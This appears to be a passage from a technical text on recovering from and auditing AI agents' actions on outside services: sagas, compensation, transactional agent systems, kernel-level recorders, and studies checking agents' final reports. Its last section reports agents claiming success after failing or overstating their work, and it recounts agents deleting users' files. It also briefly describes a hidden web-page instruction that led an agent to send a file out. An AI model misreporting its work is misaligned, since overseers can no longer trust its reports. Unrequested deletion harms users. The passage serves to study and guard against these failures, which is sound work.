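The agent should next establish whether the missing steps can still succeed. After a crash they usually can, so the agent can resume by doing only what is missing. A declined card may never work, in which case the agent should keep the finished steps only if they are useful without the rest. If A, B and C each owe $100 on separate invoices and C's card is declined, the agent should keep the first two payments and report that C hasn't paid. If the three are splitting a $300 deposit on a venue that won't accept less, the agent should refund A and B.

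Undoing the finished part of a task can incur costs, such as a cancellation fee, and somebody may already have acted on that part. If a venue has turned away another customer because it received two payments, a refund won't bring that customer back.

### Interrupted batches in LIMBO

Li tested interrupted batches with a job that records four database changes in one call. The tool inserts rows one at a time, and according to its description, rows inserted before a failure remain. The injected fault stops the call after two rows and returns a timeout. A careful agent queries the table, which is always up to date, and inserts the two missing rows. An agent that resends the whole batch duplicates the first two rows.

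With the original tools, 25% of these runs ended with duplicates. The rate fell to zero with either Li's read-back guard or a key that let the batch resume where it had stopped.

These percentages rest on very few runs. Li's totals imply 205 runs with a fault for each model in each setting, made up of six faults on each of 34 writes plus one interrupted batch. Four models therefore give only four interrupted-batch runs per setting, so 25% is one run. Even with no duplicates in four runs, the true duplicate rate could be as high as 53%, by the calculation used earlier for clean samples. The case for both remedies therefore depends more on how they work than on these numbers. Strong models may not need either remedy for this fault. In Li's larger main experiment, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had duplicate rates of 0% on the group of faults that an immediate read-back can resolve,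 which includes interrupted batches.

### Why one transaction rarely covers the job

If the three customers' balances were rows in one database, a single transaction could change all of them or none, and nobody would have to repair a half-finished deposit.

Two-phase commit lets several systems share a transaction. A coordinator first sends each system a request to prepare its change and confirm that it will be able to complete it. Once all of them have confirmed, the coordinator sends the instruction to commit. Between confirming and committing, each system has to lock the affected records so that no other change can prevent it from committing.

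Outside services rarely take part in this. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web APIs, mail servers and file-system calls have no "prepare" step, and that software on the agent's side can't supply one. Holding records is also impractical during long jobs. An agent may spend minutes thinking between two calls or wait all weekend for an approval, and few payment companies would let it block other customers' transactions in the meantime.

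Card payments have something similar, because a merchant can authorise an amount first and collect it later. The agent could authorise all three cards before collecting from any of them. If C's card were declined, A and B would face at most a temporary hold. But the email to finance can't be prepared this way.

### Sagas

Long database transactions can hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the small transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

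Call the steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and let *Uᵢ* be the compensation for *Tᵢ*. If step *j* + 1 fails, the saga runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Uⱼ*, …, *U*₂, *U*₁

For the venue deposit, the first three steps are the charges and the fourth is the email to finance. Each charge has a refund as its compensation. When C's card fails, the saga goes as follows:

| Action | Result | A has paid | B has paid | C has paid |
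|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge A | Done | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Charge B | Done | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Charge C | Declined | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Refund B | Done | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Refund A | Done | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent never sends the email. Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent had opened an account for B and then charged it, closing the account first might leave nowhere to send the refund. Here the charges are independent, so the order of the refunds doesn't matter.

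A saga exposes its intermediate states, unlike a database transaction. A's bank may send a notice of the $100 payment before the agent tries C's card.

The saga also relies on the failed step having done nothing. That is true of a declined card, but a request that timed out may have gone through. The agent must therefore find out whether the step took effect before undoing the others, or at least include it among the steps to undo.

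Someone also has to specify which action compensates for each step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery layer that takes each pair, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the developer's settings or the tool's description, and asks a language model if neither has one. An earlier proposal, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also lets a model suggest an undo action, but records whether it worked so that the model is wrong at most once. Patil, Zhang and colleagues warn that matching tools by name is not enough. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending it, but a delete call with the wrong arguments could remove several messages.

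### What compensation cannot do

A refund offsets a charge without removing it, so both appear on B's statement. Some reversals also leave a cost behind, such as a hotel's cancellation fee.

Even with files, repairing damage is different from restoring the original. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to preserve six deliberately malformed image files, which a software library was supposed to reject. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them with valid images. It later made new malformed files that the library again rejected, but their contents differed from the originals, and the task failed.

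An email can't be unsent. The agent can send a correction, but that doesn't stop the recipient from acting on the first email. Where the job allows it, irreversible steps should therefore come last, after everything that might fail.

A compensation is also a tool call, so it can time out like any other. LIMBO's refund tool rejects a second refund of the same charge, which makes a retry safe. A tool that pays B back with a new bank transfer would need a key or a reliable lookup.

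Read literally, RAC's published rollback procedure returns an error as soon as one compensation fails. If B's refund fails first, the procedure never attempts A's. For independent charges, it would be better to attempt every refund and list the ones that failed.

RAC can also hide effects because it assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless operations, such as printing text to the screen, have no opposite, and an error for each of them would get in the way. But sending an email has no opposite either, so a rollback could finish without reporting that one was sent. Labeling each such tool as either "nothing to undo" or "cannot be undone" would avoid this.

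### Transactional systems for agents

Several recent systems try to give agents some of the protection of a transaction. They differ mainly in whether they delay an effect, reverse it or leave it alone:

| System | Delays | Reverses | Cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Emails, transfers, and local changes it can hold back | Bookings and database writes, through compensations | Released emails and transfers; calls that bypass it |
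| Cordon | All outside actions; local changes stay in a private copy | Local changes | Outside actions after release |
| SagaLLM | Nothing | Completed steps, through compensations | Steps with no working compensation |
| AgentRewind | Nothing | Files in the agent's workspace | Network requests and calls to outside services |

Atomix has the strongest evidence on irreversible effects. Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow with a real mail and web endpoint and made it abort for five reasons, 100 times each. Atomix let out none of the 500 invalid messages. Ordinary saga compensation let out 400, and a method that restores a checkpoint and replays the steps let out 200. All of them delivered the 500 valid messages in a control test. Two other methods also let out no invalid messages, but needed more code for each tool. Atomix's protection depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. When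 Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the irreversible action, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery on 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks with no leftovers or duplicates. Six of the seven alternatives finished between 0% and 7% that cleanly, but the seventh, checkpoint replay, finished 53%, statistically indistinguishable from Atomix. The researchers used their own versions of each method and chose the fault rate as a stress test.

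Delaying an effect opens a new gap between the trace and the world. When Atomix holds an email back, it gives the agent an artificial "queued" reply. If the job later aborts, Atomix discards the email. Anyone who takes that reply to mean the email was sent will be wrong, so the log needs a later entry recording whether the email was released or cancelled.

Delay doesn't guarantee that several outside actions succeed together, either. Suppose a system holds back all three charges until the agent has finished planning. It then releases the charges to A and B, but C's bank declines the card. Atomix has the same problem when it releases two irreversible actions and the second fails. It retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went out and which didn't.

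*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps local file changes in a private copy and puts outside actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole job before it applies the file changes and releases the actions. Its crash handling is its most useful feature for an investigator. If the job had no recorded progress, Cordon aborts it automatically. If a command was running and left only some of its receipts, Cordon flags the job for manual review, because the receipts aren't enough to establish how far the command got. It resends an outside action only if there is evidence that the first dispatch didn't complete.

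Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's rollback on only five scripted failures. They undid each one, and all 15 checks that work could resume afterwards passed. The typical rollback took about 4 milliseconds. These results cover local state, which is the easier part of the problem.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model plan the whole job, including a compensation for each step, and runs the compensations in reverse order if a step fails. Perera and colleagues, who built a competing system called RAC, couldn't get the published code to work, so they tested a version they had repaired themselves. In one of their tasks, which closely resembles the venue deposit, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two.

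| Method | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent told how to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM, repaired version | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs per cell are too few to rank the methods, but they show that the tested systems do not yet reliably undo two bookings. The flights in this task were unrelated, so cancelling them was right only because of the instructions. RAC always rolls back everything, so if one of three separate invoices failed, it would refund the other two customers, who owed the money.

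Compensation can also do harm when a system keeps changing its plan. Perera and colleagues gave SagaLLM an impossible scheduling task and removed the limits on its planning. Before stopping, it replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could have been a refund or a cancellation in a live system.

AgentRewind returns both the files and the agent's conversation to an earlier checkpoint and adds a summary of what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, the conversation left out changes that were still in the files, and the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding.

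That last result is a warning for jobs with outside effects, which AgentRewind can't undo. AgentRewind doesn't repeat calls made before the checkpoint, because it takes their results from its log. But if the agent charges customers A and B and then rewinds to a point before the charges, the money has still moved, and the restored conversation contains no charge calls. Unless the summary mentions the payments, the agent may well charge both customers again. Zhuang and colleagues tested engineering work on files, so we can't tell from their results how often this would happen.

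### What the record must keep

Whoever undoes part of a job should keep the original entries and add to them. For each step, the record needs the original action with its arguments, time and the service's own identifier. It needs the same details for the compensation, with a link to the action it was meant to offset. It also needs a statement of what is left over, including anything still unknown. If A's refund succeeds and B's times out, the record for the venue deposit would contain:

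| Original action | Compensation | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Charged A $100, confirmed | Refunded A $100, confirmed | A charge and a refund on A's statement |
| Charged B $100, confirmed | Refund to B requested, timed out | Unknown: B is out either $100 or nothing |
| Tried to charge C $100, declined | None needed | Nothing |
| Email to finance, not sent | None needed | Nothing |

As with any other action, the system should write the compensation's entry before sending the refund.

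A single status such as "rolled back" would hide the difference between the first two rows. Atomix has four labels for aborted work. "Clean" means the compensation succeeded, and "leaked" means an irreversible effect occurred before the abort. "Unresolved" covers failed or missing compensations and leftover costs, while "partial commit" means some irreversible actions took effect and others failed. Cordon marks each outside action as pending, released, aborted or manually recovered. An operator who sees "unresolved" next to B's refund knows to check that refund.

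The net balance can't replace these entries, because it can hide a refunded charge. Totals across customers can hide even more. Suppose A and B are each charged $100, but A's refund never arrives and B's goes through twice. The company has collected and repaid $200, so its total is zero, but A is still out $100 and B has $100 too much.

A harness that rewinds the agent's conversation should keep its own log intact, because the record of the abandoned attempt may be the only local evidence of a charge. Patil and colleagues suggest that agents give each service a transaction identifier, which the service could use to find and possibly roll back everything from one job. If the payment company stored that identifier with both the charge and the refund, an operator could match the two even after losing the agent's log.

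## Recording effects that tool-call logs leave out

Even an intact log covers only the actions an agent takes through logged tools. When an agent runs a script, the log shows only the command, its printed output and its exit code, a number the program returns when it ends, which by convention is zero if it succeeded.

### One command, many effects

Suppose an agent's tool call runs a billing script that charges 300 customers, writes a receipt file for each, starts a second program that emails the receipts, and schedules a reminder for Monday. The call returns after a minute with exit code 0.

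| Effect | State when the call returns | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 300 charges | Finished | Only what the script printed |
| 300 receipt files | Finished | Only what the script printed |
| 300 emails | Partly sent, by a program that is still running | Nothing about emails sent later |
| One reminder job | Waiting until Monday | Nothing about what happens on Monday |

If the agent wrote the script, the trace also contains the script's text, and a reader can work out what the script should have done. But the number of charges depends on the customer file the script read when it ran, and that file may have changed since.

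The exit code adds little information about what a script did, because a shell script normally keeps running after a failed command and returns the exit code of its last command. A script can therefore fail to charge 40 customers, print "done" and return 0.

The text of a command may not show how much it affects. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deletions happened most often when Codex ran with full access and no sandbox, the barrier that limits which files an agent can touch. The model tried to point HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A reader who finds a command that deletes "the folder in HOME" can't tell from that line which folder it was or what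 it contained.

### Commands that change before they run

A harness usually logs a command as the model wrote it, but several programs process the text before anything runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into five steps. The harness packs the arguments, a wrapper passes them to a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the target program, and that program parses them again. Along the way, the text can lose its quotation marks, get cut short, or have an argument split or dropped.

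On Windows, for example, the software underneath a shell called Git Bash cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. If the agent passes 500 customer numbers of 20 characters each to a billing program in one argument, the program receives only the first 409. The tool-call log contains all 500, and unless the cut causes an error, the agent will probably report that it billed everyone.

Rerunning old commands to look for such changes would be unsafe, so Yang and colleagues replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only reported what it received. They used the receiving program's own parser to decide whether the command's meaning had changed, since two different texts can mean the same thing.

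The main sample was 47,828 shell calls from six developers' ordinary work on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The replay showed no altered Bash calls outside this group, so the tool altered a smaller share of all Bash calls. In 80.7% of the calls with altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error. All ten harnesses in the study altered some calls.

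Such failures look like the model's mistakes. When production failures were judged from the traces alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the route had caused more than half of them. An investigator who suspects the route needs to compare the arguments in the trace with a log of those the target program received.

Yang and colleagues propose a repair that sends the command through a channel the faulty step doesn't parse, such as a file, and refuses any command it can't deliver unchanged. In their benchmark, it recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a call was altered. One repair may not be enough, because an early alteration can hide a later one. On one route, 38 of the 69 failures appeared only after the researchers had fixed the first faulty step.

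### Success responses that mean less than they seem to

A wrapper can also make an action look more complete than it is. HTTP status code 202 means that a service has accepted a request but not finished processing it. A wrapper that treats every code from 200 to 299 as a success will report "email sent" when the mail service has only accepted the request. If the service rejects the address an hour later, the trace still shows the email as sent.

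Some services return the normal success code and put the error in the response body. Suppose a batch charge returns 200 with three results: A paid, B paid, C declined. A wrapper that checks only the status code, or shortens the response to save space in the model's context, may drop the line about C. The wrapper should give the model separate results for "accepted" and "completed", pass on every item's error, and store the full response in the log.

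No wrapper can pass on an error that the service never reports. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. In one people search, they asked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees:

| Job level | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No limit | 160,884 |
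| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |

All four requests returned the normal success code. When a request used a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the size limit and returned as many results as it did with no limit. The longer job title matched nothing, although the service had thousands of vice presidents on file.

When a service had published its rule in a form that software could check, it returned an error for such mistakes in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the written description, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. After a silent failure, models detected the problem in 12% of runs and repaired it in none. In 41%, they told the user that no such records existed. Adding the permitted values to the tool's machine-readable description cut one kind of wrong request from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The authors all work for Monid, whose platform they used to reach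 the services.

An agent that reads back a charge is also running a search. If it looks for B's payment with the status "successful" but the service stores "succeeded", it finds nothing and charges B again. Before relying on a read-back, a developer should check that it finds a charge known to exist and that each filter changes the results.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. The audit traced most of the silent failures it confirmed to the wrapper, the API or the tool, and fewer to misreading by the agent. It collected examples and didn't try to estimate how often tools fail this way.

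### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. He then couldn't find the folder or the files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and bases its account on Gupta's report. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells his explanation:

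1. The agent ran a command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
2. The agent moved the files to the folder, which didn't exist.
3. Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new file name. Each file took that name and overwrote the one before it.
4. Only the last file survived.

The evidence that Gupta lost his files is good, but the explanation is much less certain. Part of the evidence that the first command failed is Gemini's later guess that it "likely failed silently". Gupta noted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written his analysis with AI help.

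In a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, readers disputed the third step. One objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another noticed that the folder listing in Gupta's transcript showed no file with the missing folder's name, though the overwriting should have left one. According to Microsoft's documentation, the move command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. The agent may have run its commands that way, but nobody in the discussion established that it had.

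The agent could have listed the folder after trying to create it and stopped when it wasn't there, but WinBuzzer reports that it never made this check. An operating-system record of file operations would probably have settled the dispute over what happened to the files, because it would show whether Windows created the folder and each file's new name and location. Gupta's transcript contained only the commands and their printed output.

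### Four places to record

| Where | What it records | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and results | Most of what scripts and the programs they start do | Logging code that needs updates when the framework changes |
| Tool server | Arguments received, requests sent, answers received | Actions that bypass the server, and the conversation behind each call | Access to the server, and an identifier shared with the harness |
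| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | Changes on other machines, and the reason for an action unless something links it to the model's traffic | Administrator rights, many events to store, and up to 8% more running time in the tests below |
| Receiving service | Charges, emails and other changes it carried out | Changes on the agent's machine, and the agent's reasons | Dependence on the service for access and on how long it keeps records |

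Framework logs are the easiest to read because they follow the agent's work. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes one scheme, AgentOps, which nests records of reasoning, planning, tasks, tool calls and model calls. But *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can act outside what the framework monitors by running a single shell command.

Tool server records also include the request sent to the outside service. However, *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that client and server records give an end-to-end view only if the two sides pass on shared context, such as the trace identifier mentioned earlier.

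A recorder at the operating-system level doesn't depend on the agent's code to report anything. But in its records, a program writing 300 receipts looks much the same whether or not a user asked for them. Three recent systems, all tested on Linux, try to connect such events to the agent. They use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs.

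### AgentSight

AgentSight collects the model's messages and the machine's activity separately, then matches them.

1. It copies the model's traffic on the agent's machine, inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. The agent's code needs no changes.
2. It records the programs that the agent starts, the programs those start in turn, and the files and connections they open.
3. It links events to a model reply if they come from the agent's family of programs, follow the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or contain the same file names, addresses or commands.
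4. A second language model reads the combined record and describes anything suspicious.

In the billing job, AgentSight could connect the model's reply "run the billing script" to the script, the receipt files and the mail program.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. In the second case, the second model noticed that an agent kept repeating a failing search. In the third, AgentSight tracked six coding agents and recorded 3,153 events even after merging, including delays caused by agents competing for the same files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't measure how many links it misses or gets wrong. Matching by time is especially error-prone when several agents work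 at once.

AgentSight also loses track of work that passes to programs outside the agent's process tree. The system's scheduler, which is outside that tree, starts the reminder job on Monday, days after the model's reply.

### Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe

Agent-Warden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe, handles Monday's job by marking files as well as programs. It starts by marking the agent and then applies four rules:

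| Event | What gets the mark | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| A marked program starts another | The new program | The mail program |
| A marked program writes to a file | The file | The list of scheduled jobs |
| A program reads a marked file | That program | The scheduler on Monday |
| A marked program ends | The program that started it | The shell that ran the script |

If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, and *τ* is 1 for anything marked and 0 otherwise, the update is

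*τᵥ* ← *τᵥ* ∨ *τᵤ*

where ∨ means "or". The formula can add marks but never remove them. Once the scheduler has read the agent's job list, it has the mark too, and by the first rule so does every job it starts later, including jobs that have nothing to do with the agent. A mark therefore means that the agent may have influenced something, and an investigator still has to check whether it did.

In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read the file later. Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain of events every time. Langfuse, a framework-level recorder, could not trace the chain past the file because nobody had added its logging code to the second program. All 120 runs used the same prepared chain, so they show that the result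 is repeatable but not how well Agent-Warden would work on an unfamiliar job.

Agent-Warden doesn't read the model's messages, so it can connect a file to the agent but not to a particular instruction. It also leaves out network traffic and some less common ways of accessing files. The marks on files disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel reclaims the memory, so a restart on Sunday would break the link to Monday's reminder.

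*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It copies the model's traffic, gives each new prompt a numbered label, and passes that label on through programs, files and network connections. If two prompts each led to a scheduled job, an investigator could tell which prompt caused which job. A new prompt gets a new label even if the agent has read a file with an old one, and AgentLoupe records the connection between the two labels. This limits how far each label spreads while keeping the earlier influence visible.

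Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In the first, the system's scheduler ran a job that an agent had set up earlier, and AgentLoupe traced the job's network connection back to the original request. In the second, one session wrote an instruction into a file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would miss both links, but they don't report running it on these cases. They also don't measure how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or loses one. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them.

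The two systems that read model traffic had these effects on running time:

| Task | AgentSight, its authors' test | AgentSight, AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because the figures come from three runs per task in the first test and five in the second, and an agent's running time varies with the number of model calls it makes. When Bao and colleagues switched off label passing, AgentLoupe's overhead on compiling fell to about zero, so following effects through files accounts for nearly all of the overhead on that task. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% on a synthetic workload of rapid program starts and file operations. For most operators, a slowdown of a few per cent will probably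 matter less than storing the events and finding someone to read them.

### Effects inside a remote service

None of these systems can show whether B paid, because an operating-system recorder on the agent's machine covers only the agent's side of the connection. A recorder that copies readable traffic could be extended to include payment requests, but if the acknowledgement were lost, its record would be as ambiguous as the trace.

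Such a record can still show that a retry is safe. If it reliably covers the machine that sends the charge and shows no open connection during the call, the request never left. It can also reveal retries that the client library made but did not report to the model, provided that it captures the contents of the traffic, because one connection can carry several requests.

The recorder also has to run on the machine that sends the outside request. If the tool server and the harness run on different machines, a recorder next to the harness captures the call to the tool server but not the request to the payment company.

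### Choosing where to record

An operator can choose by working back from the effects that matter.

1. List what the agent's permissions allow it to change. An agent that can run scripts can usually change anything that its user account can, whatever its tools are called.
2. For each effect, find out where the lasting change ends up, and record it as close to that place as possible.
3. Ask whether the effect can happen after the call returns. If so, the recorder has to keep running after the agent stops.
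4. Keep the framework log as well, since it contains the instruction, and pass a shared identifier to the other levels where they accept one.
5. If no available record covers a serious effect, take away that route. For example, an operator can block scripts from reaching the payment service and send every charge through one tool server that keeps a log.

For common kinds of effect, this leads to the following choices:

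| Effect | Main record | When to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files in one folder | A copy or list of file fingerprints from before and after | Add an operating-system record to find out which program made a change, or to catch files that existed only briefly |
| Programs that keep running and jobs scheduled for later | An operating-system record that follows files | Save the list of scheduled jobs before any restart |
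| Charges, emails and other changes at an outside service | The service's records | Add the tool server's log to connect each change to a call |
| Requests that a service has only queued | The service's status lookup, repeated until the work ends | Add an alert for requests that stay unfinished too long |

Comparing the files before and after takes little effort and would have shown Gupta exactly which ones were missing. If he had also kept a copy, he could have restored them. The comparison would not have shown which command removed them.

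The operator should test a recorder with known effects before relying on it. A short script can change ten files, start a program that keeps running after the call ends, schedule a job for the next day and send one request to a test service. The operator then checks how many of these effects appear in the records and whether each can be traced to the call that caused it. An update to the harness, the encryption library or the operating system can break a recorder without warning, so the test is worth repeating after each update.

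## Checking the agent's final report

A recorder helps only if someone looks at it, and an overseer who reads "all three customers charged" in the agent's final report has little reason to look. The overseer can check that sentence against the trace to see whether the agent described its own calls correctly, and against the payment company's records to see whether the customers paid. A report can pass one check and fail the other, as the charge to B showed.

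### Reports compared with the world

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents announce success after failing, using 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. In this test, an agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks the final state of the database. Agents failed 1,730 of the runs. In 616 of those, the agent announced success in its last message (36% of failures and 6% of all runs).

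| Domain | Runs | Failures | Announced success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Someone reading a success message needs to know what share of such messages are wrong. Advani doesn't report this share, but the counts give a lower limit. If the agents announced success in all 8,146 runs that succeeded, 616 of 8,762 success messages were wrong, or 7%. If they announced it in fewer of those runs, the share is higher. The same calculation gives lower limits of about 11% for the airline, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

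In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can independently check the actual state, which may expose a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one domain with 15 false claims. Models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 announcing success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

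A run is labelled a "false success" if the task failed and the closing message contains phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" without admitting a failure. The label doesn't establish whether the action named in the message took place. For example, if an agent refunds $245 against company policy and tells the customer so, the task fails and the message counts as a false success, even though it is true. Advani compared 200 labels with a person's judgement and found 91.5% agreement, so the phrases are a reasonable way to separate announcements of success from admissions of failure. Still, the 616 false successes are best read as failed runs that sounded successful, since some of their closing messages may be true.

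Advani's second dataset avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, some agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent wrote "success". The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents.

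Current models make false claims too, at least when they control robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents 30 manipulation tasks with simulated robot arms. The agent decided when it had finished, and a separate program scored the result without telling the agent.

| Agent | Episodes that ended in a completion claim | Claims that were false | Failed episodes that ended in a claim |
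|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 26.0% | 82.1% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 21.8% | 70.9% |

For someone who has just read "done", the relevant figure is the share of completion claims that were false, roughly one in four. The share of failed tasks that the agent claimed to have completed is much larger because it leaves out all the successes.

The agents often had evidence that they had failed. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh instance of a model only the last camera images the agent had received, and it recognised the failure behind 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, this was the same model that had made the claims. The agents had made most of these false claims without looking again.

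A task can fail even when every grasp succeeds, and checking individual actions helped little. When the software told the agent that a grasp or placement had failed, the share of failed episodes ending in a claim of success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. With 60 episodes in each condition and a success rate of 73.3%, that works out to a drop from 14 of 16 failures to 13 of 16, a difference of one episode.

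Agents that act on outside services may have no such picture to look at. Of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, 90% ended with the agent reporting completion, and Li found that 80% also had an empty list of uncertain operations. Some of these reports matched the trace. Redelivery leaves no sign in the trace, so a more careful or honest agent would have written the same report.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents modified other agents, and the researchers checked the modified agents' claims against effect logs, the final state and the output files. In 13 of 33 runs, at least one test case contained a contradiction.

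### Reports compared with the trace

Real coding sessions provide much more material for checking reports against logs, because their tool calls are logged even when nobody recorded the effects. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model to split each final report into claims, then matched the claims to actions in the log. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions.

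That figure partly reflects the counting rule, which matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated twelve files" counts as one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and a session with those numbers cannot score above 7%. The result shows that reports are short, as good reports should be, since most actions in a coding session are of no interest once the work is finished.

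A sparse report is a weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports covered only 1.6 percentage points less of the log than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. A model judged whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3% of them. To test the model, they judged 99 of the claims by hand:

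| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of 99 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each of them chose "supported", chance alone would produce agreement on 45.5%. Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The model was far too generous to the agents, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. The hand-made judgements can't replace it, because the 99 claims were a sample balanced across the model's verdicts and not a random one.

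One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push command. Such claims are unsupported but not proven false, since a script can push changes without a push command appearing in the log.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher checked 435 reports from the same collection against the preceding conversation and tool records, and a second verified the results. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

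They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the user's pull request was tracking a different branch. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. Someone skimming the traces would find a real push and a real health check, so the reader has to confirm that each entry concerns the same branch, version or customer as the claim.

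*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work. Objections became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving misreporting rose. The study counted only misreports that developers noticed and complained about.

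### What a reader can recover from a report

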